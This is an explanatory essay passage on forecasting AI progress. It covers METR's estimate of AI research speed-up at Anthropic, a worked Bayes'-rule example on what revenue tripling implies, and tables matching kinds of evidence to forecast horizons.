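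The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR saw several plausible readings of the redacted material.

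The disagreement depends largely on how much of AI research is open-ended. There is a clear measure of success for making a training script faster, but not for choosing which experiment to run. METR's staff found the models' attempts at designing evaluations, another open-ended task, to be of no use. The evidence so far supports a real speed-up in the measurable parts of AI research, but not yet a research process that runs without people. OpenAI's two flat months have almost no bearing on the question, because sales would look much the same whether or not its researchers were working twice as fast.

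### A worked example with Bayes' rule

You and Bye called each further year of tripling revenue important evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should change a forecast. Take two invented hypotheses:

- Lasting growth: AI keeps taking on new kinds of work, and the industry's revenue keeps multiplying for many years.
- Leveling off: adoption of AI for the current kinds of work runs its course within a few years, and growth falls to ordinary rates.

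Suppose that a forecaster gives lasting growth a 20% chance, so that the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. News then arrives that the industry's revenue has at least tripled in a year. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance under lasting growth and a 20% chance under leveling off, because the current wave of adoption could last another year. The news was three times as likely under lasting growth, so:

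New odds = 0.25 × (60% / 20%) = 0.75

New probability = 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 43%

The news that revenue tripled roughly doubles the probability of lasting growth, but leveling off is still more likely. If revenue had not tripled, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, and the probability of lasting growth would have fallen to 11%.

The 20% is the easiest figure to abuse. The forecaster already knew that the AI industry was in the middle of a boom, so the growth rates of ordinary companies badly understate the chance of one more fast year. Someone who relied on those rates anyway might replace the 20% with 2%, because hardly any large company grows that fast. The ratio would then be 30 and the probability 88%.

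Suppose the forecaster hears only that one company's revenue tripled. This could happen even if the industry's growth is leveling off, because the company could have taken customers from a rival. If the chance of it happening is 40% when growth is leveling off and still 60% when growth is lasting, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of lasting growth rises only to 27%. The update should be smaller still if journalists picked the company because it was growing fastest.

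Test scores can add to the evidence from the industry revenue figure, but not as much as they seem to. Suppose fast-rising scores have an 80% chance if growth lasts and a 40% chance if it levels off, a ratio of 2. Multiplying this by the revenue figure's ratio of 3 gives 6, which would be right if revenue and scores were independent under each hypothesis. But heavy investment in computing can raise both, since it pays for better models and for the capacity to serve more customers.

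If revenue has tripled even though growth is about to level off, an investment boom is a likely reason, and it probably raised test scores too. Suppose that, given that revenue tripled, the chance of fast-rising scores is 75% if growth is about to level off and 90% if it will last. Fast-rising scores would then multiply the odds of lasting growth by only 1.2.

| News | Chance under lasting growth | Chance under leveling off | Ratio | Probability of lasting growth (was 20%) |
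|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's revenue triples | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Industry revenue triples | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Industry revenue triples and scores rise fast, with a shared cause | 54% | 15% | 3.6 | 47% |
| The same news, wrongly treated as independent | 48% | 8% | 6 | 60% |

All these probabilities are made up, and different ones would give different answers. But the first three rows stay in the same order as long as a single company can grow at its rivals' expense and the scores provide some independent information.

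### Matching the evidence to the forecast

The same reasoning shows how long to wait before changing a forecast. If two companies start with the same revenue, and one triples it each year while the other doubles it, their revenues will differ by 3% after a month, 11% after three months and 50% after a year. One large order or a holiday week can easily produce a 3% difference, so one month of figures is almost useless for telling the two apart. Three months of clean, consistently defined figures help somewhat, and a year is usually enough.

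Time horizons take about as long as revenue figures to show a change in pace. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months instead of the seven months METR first reported, they would be about 30% longer after a quarter and three times as long after a year. Individual horizons have often been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. Detecting a speedup therefore takes about a year of models rather than a single new one.

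A forecaster should also prefer evidence that is few steps away from the outcome being forecast. Next quarter's sales are one step from this month's, which is why Anthropic's run rates worked well over a few weeks. A model's test ranking is several steps further from sales, because customers also have to notice the model, like it, be able to afford it and have a reason to leave their current supplier.

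| Question | Time span | Most useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will one developer sell? | Next quarter | Its recent run rates, if it calculated them the same way | Its test rankings |
| How much will one developer sell? | One to two years | Customer commitments and losses, and how its models compare with rivals' on customers' own work | Its run rate extended at last year's growth |
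| How much will the industry sell? | One to two years | Combined revenue, prices and computing capacity | One company's good or bad quarter |
| What can the best models do? | Now | Several tests, including open-ended ones that people score | Revenue |
| Will AI speed up AI research? | One to three years | Measured speed-ups inside developers, and tests of research judgment | Revenue |
| Will AI transform the economy? | Five years or more | The output of industries that use AI, and the industry's revenue over several years | A single quarter's sales or a single model's time horizon |

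Revenue matters indirectly to forecasts of AI research because it helps pay for computing power. OpenAI's two months of flat revenue matter little to those forecasts, but two flat years across the industry would matter much more, because investors would probably pay for fewer data centers.

Neither revenue nor capability tests are enough on their own for long-range economic forecasts. Todd's forecasts for 2026 were far too low on mathematics and now look too high on revenue, so even a correct forecast of capability could have led to a poor forecast of sales. Studies like that of Demirer, Musolff and Yang measure one of the steps between capability and economic growth, and repeating them each year would show whether releases were starting to catch up with coding. If releases were catching up, a rise in test scores would be better evidence of future economic growth than it was in 2026.
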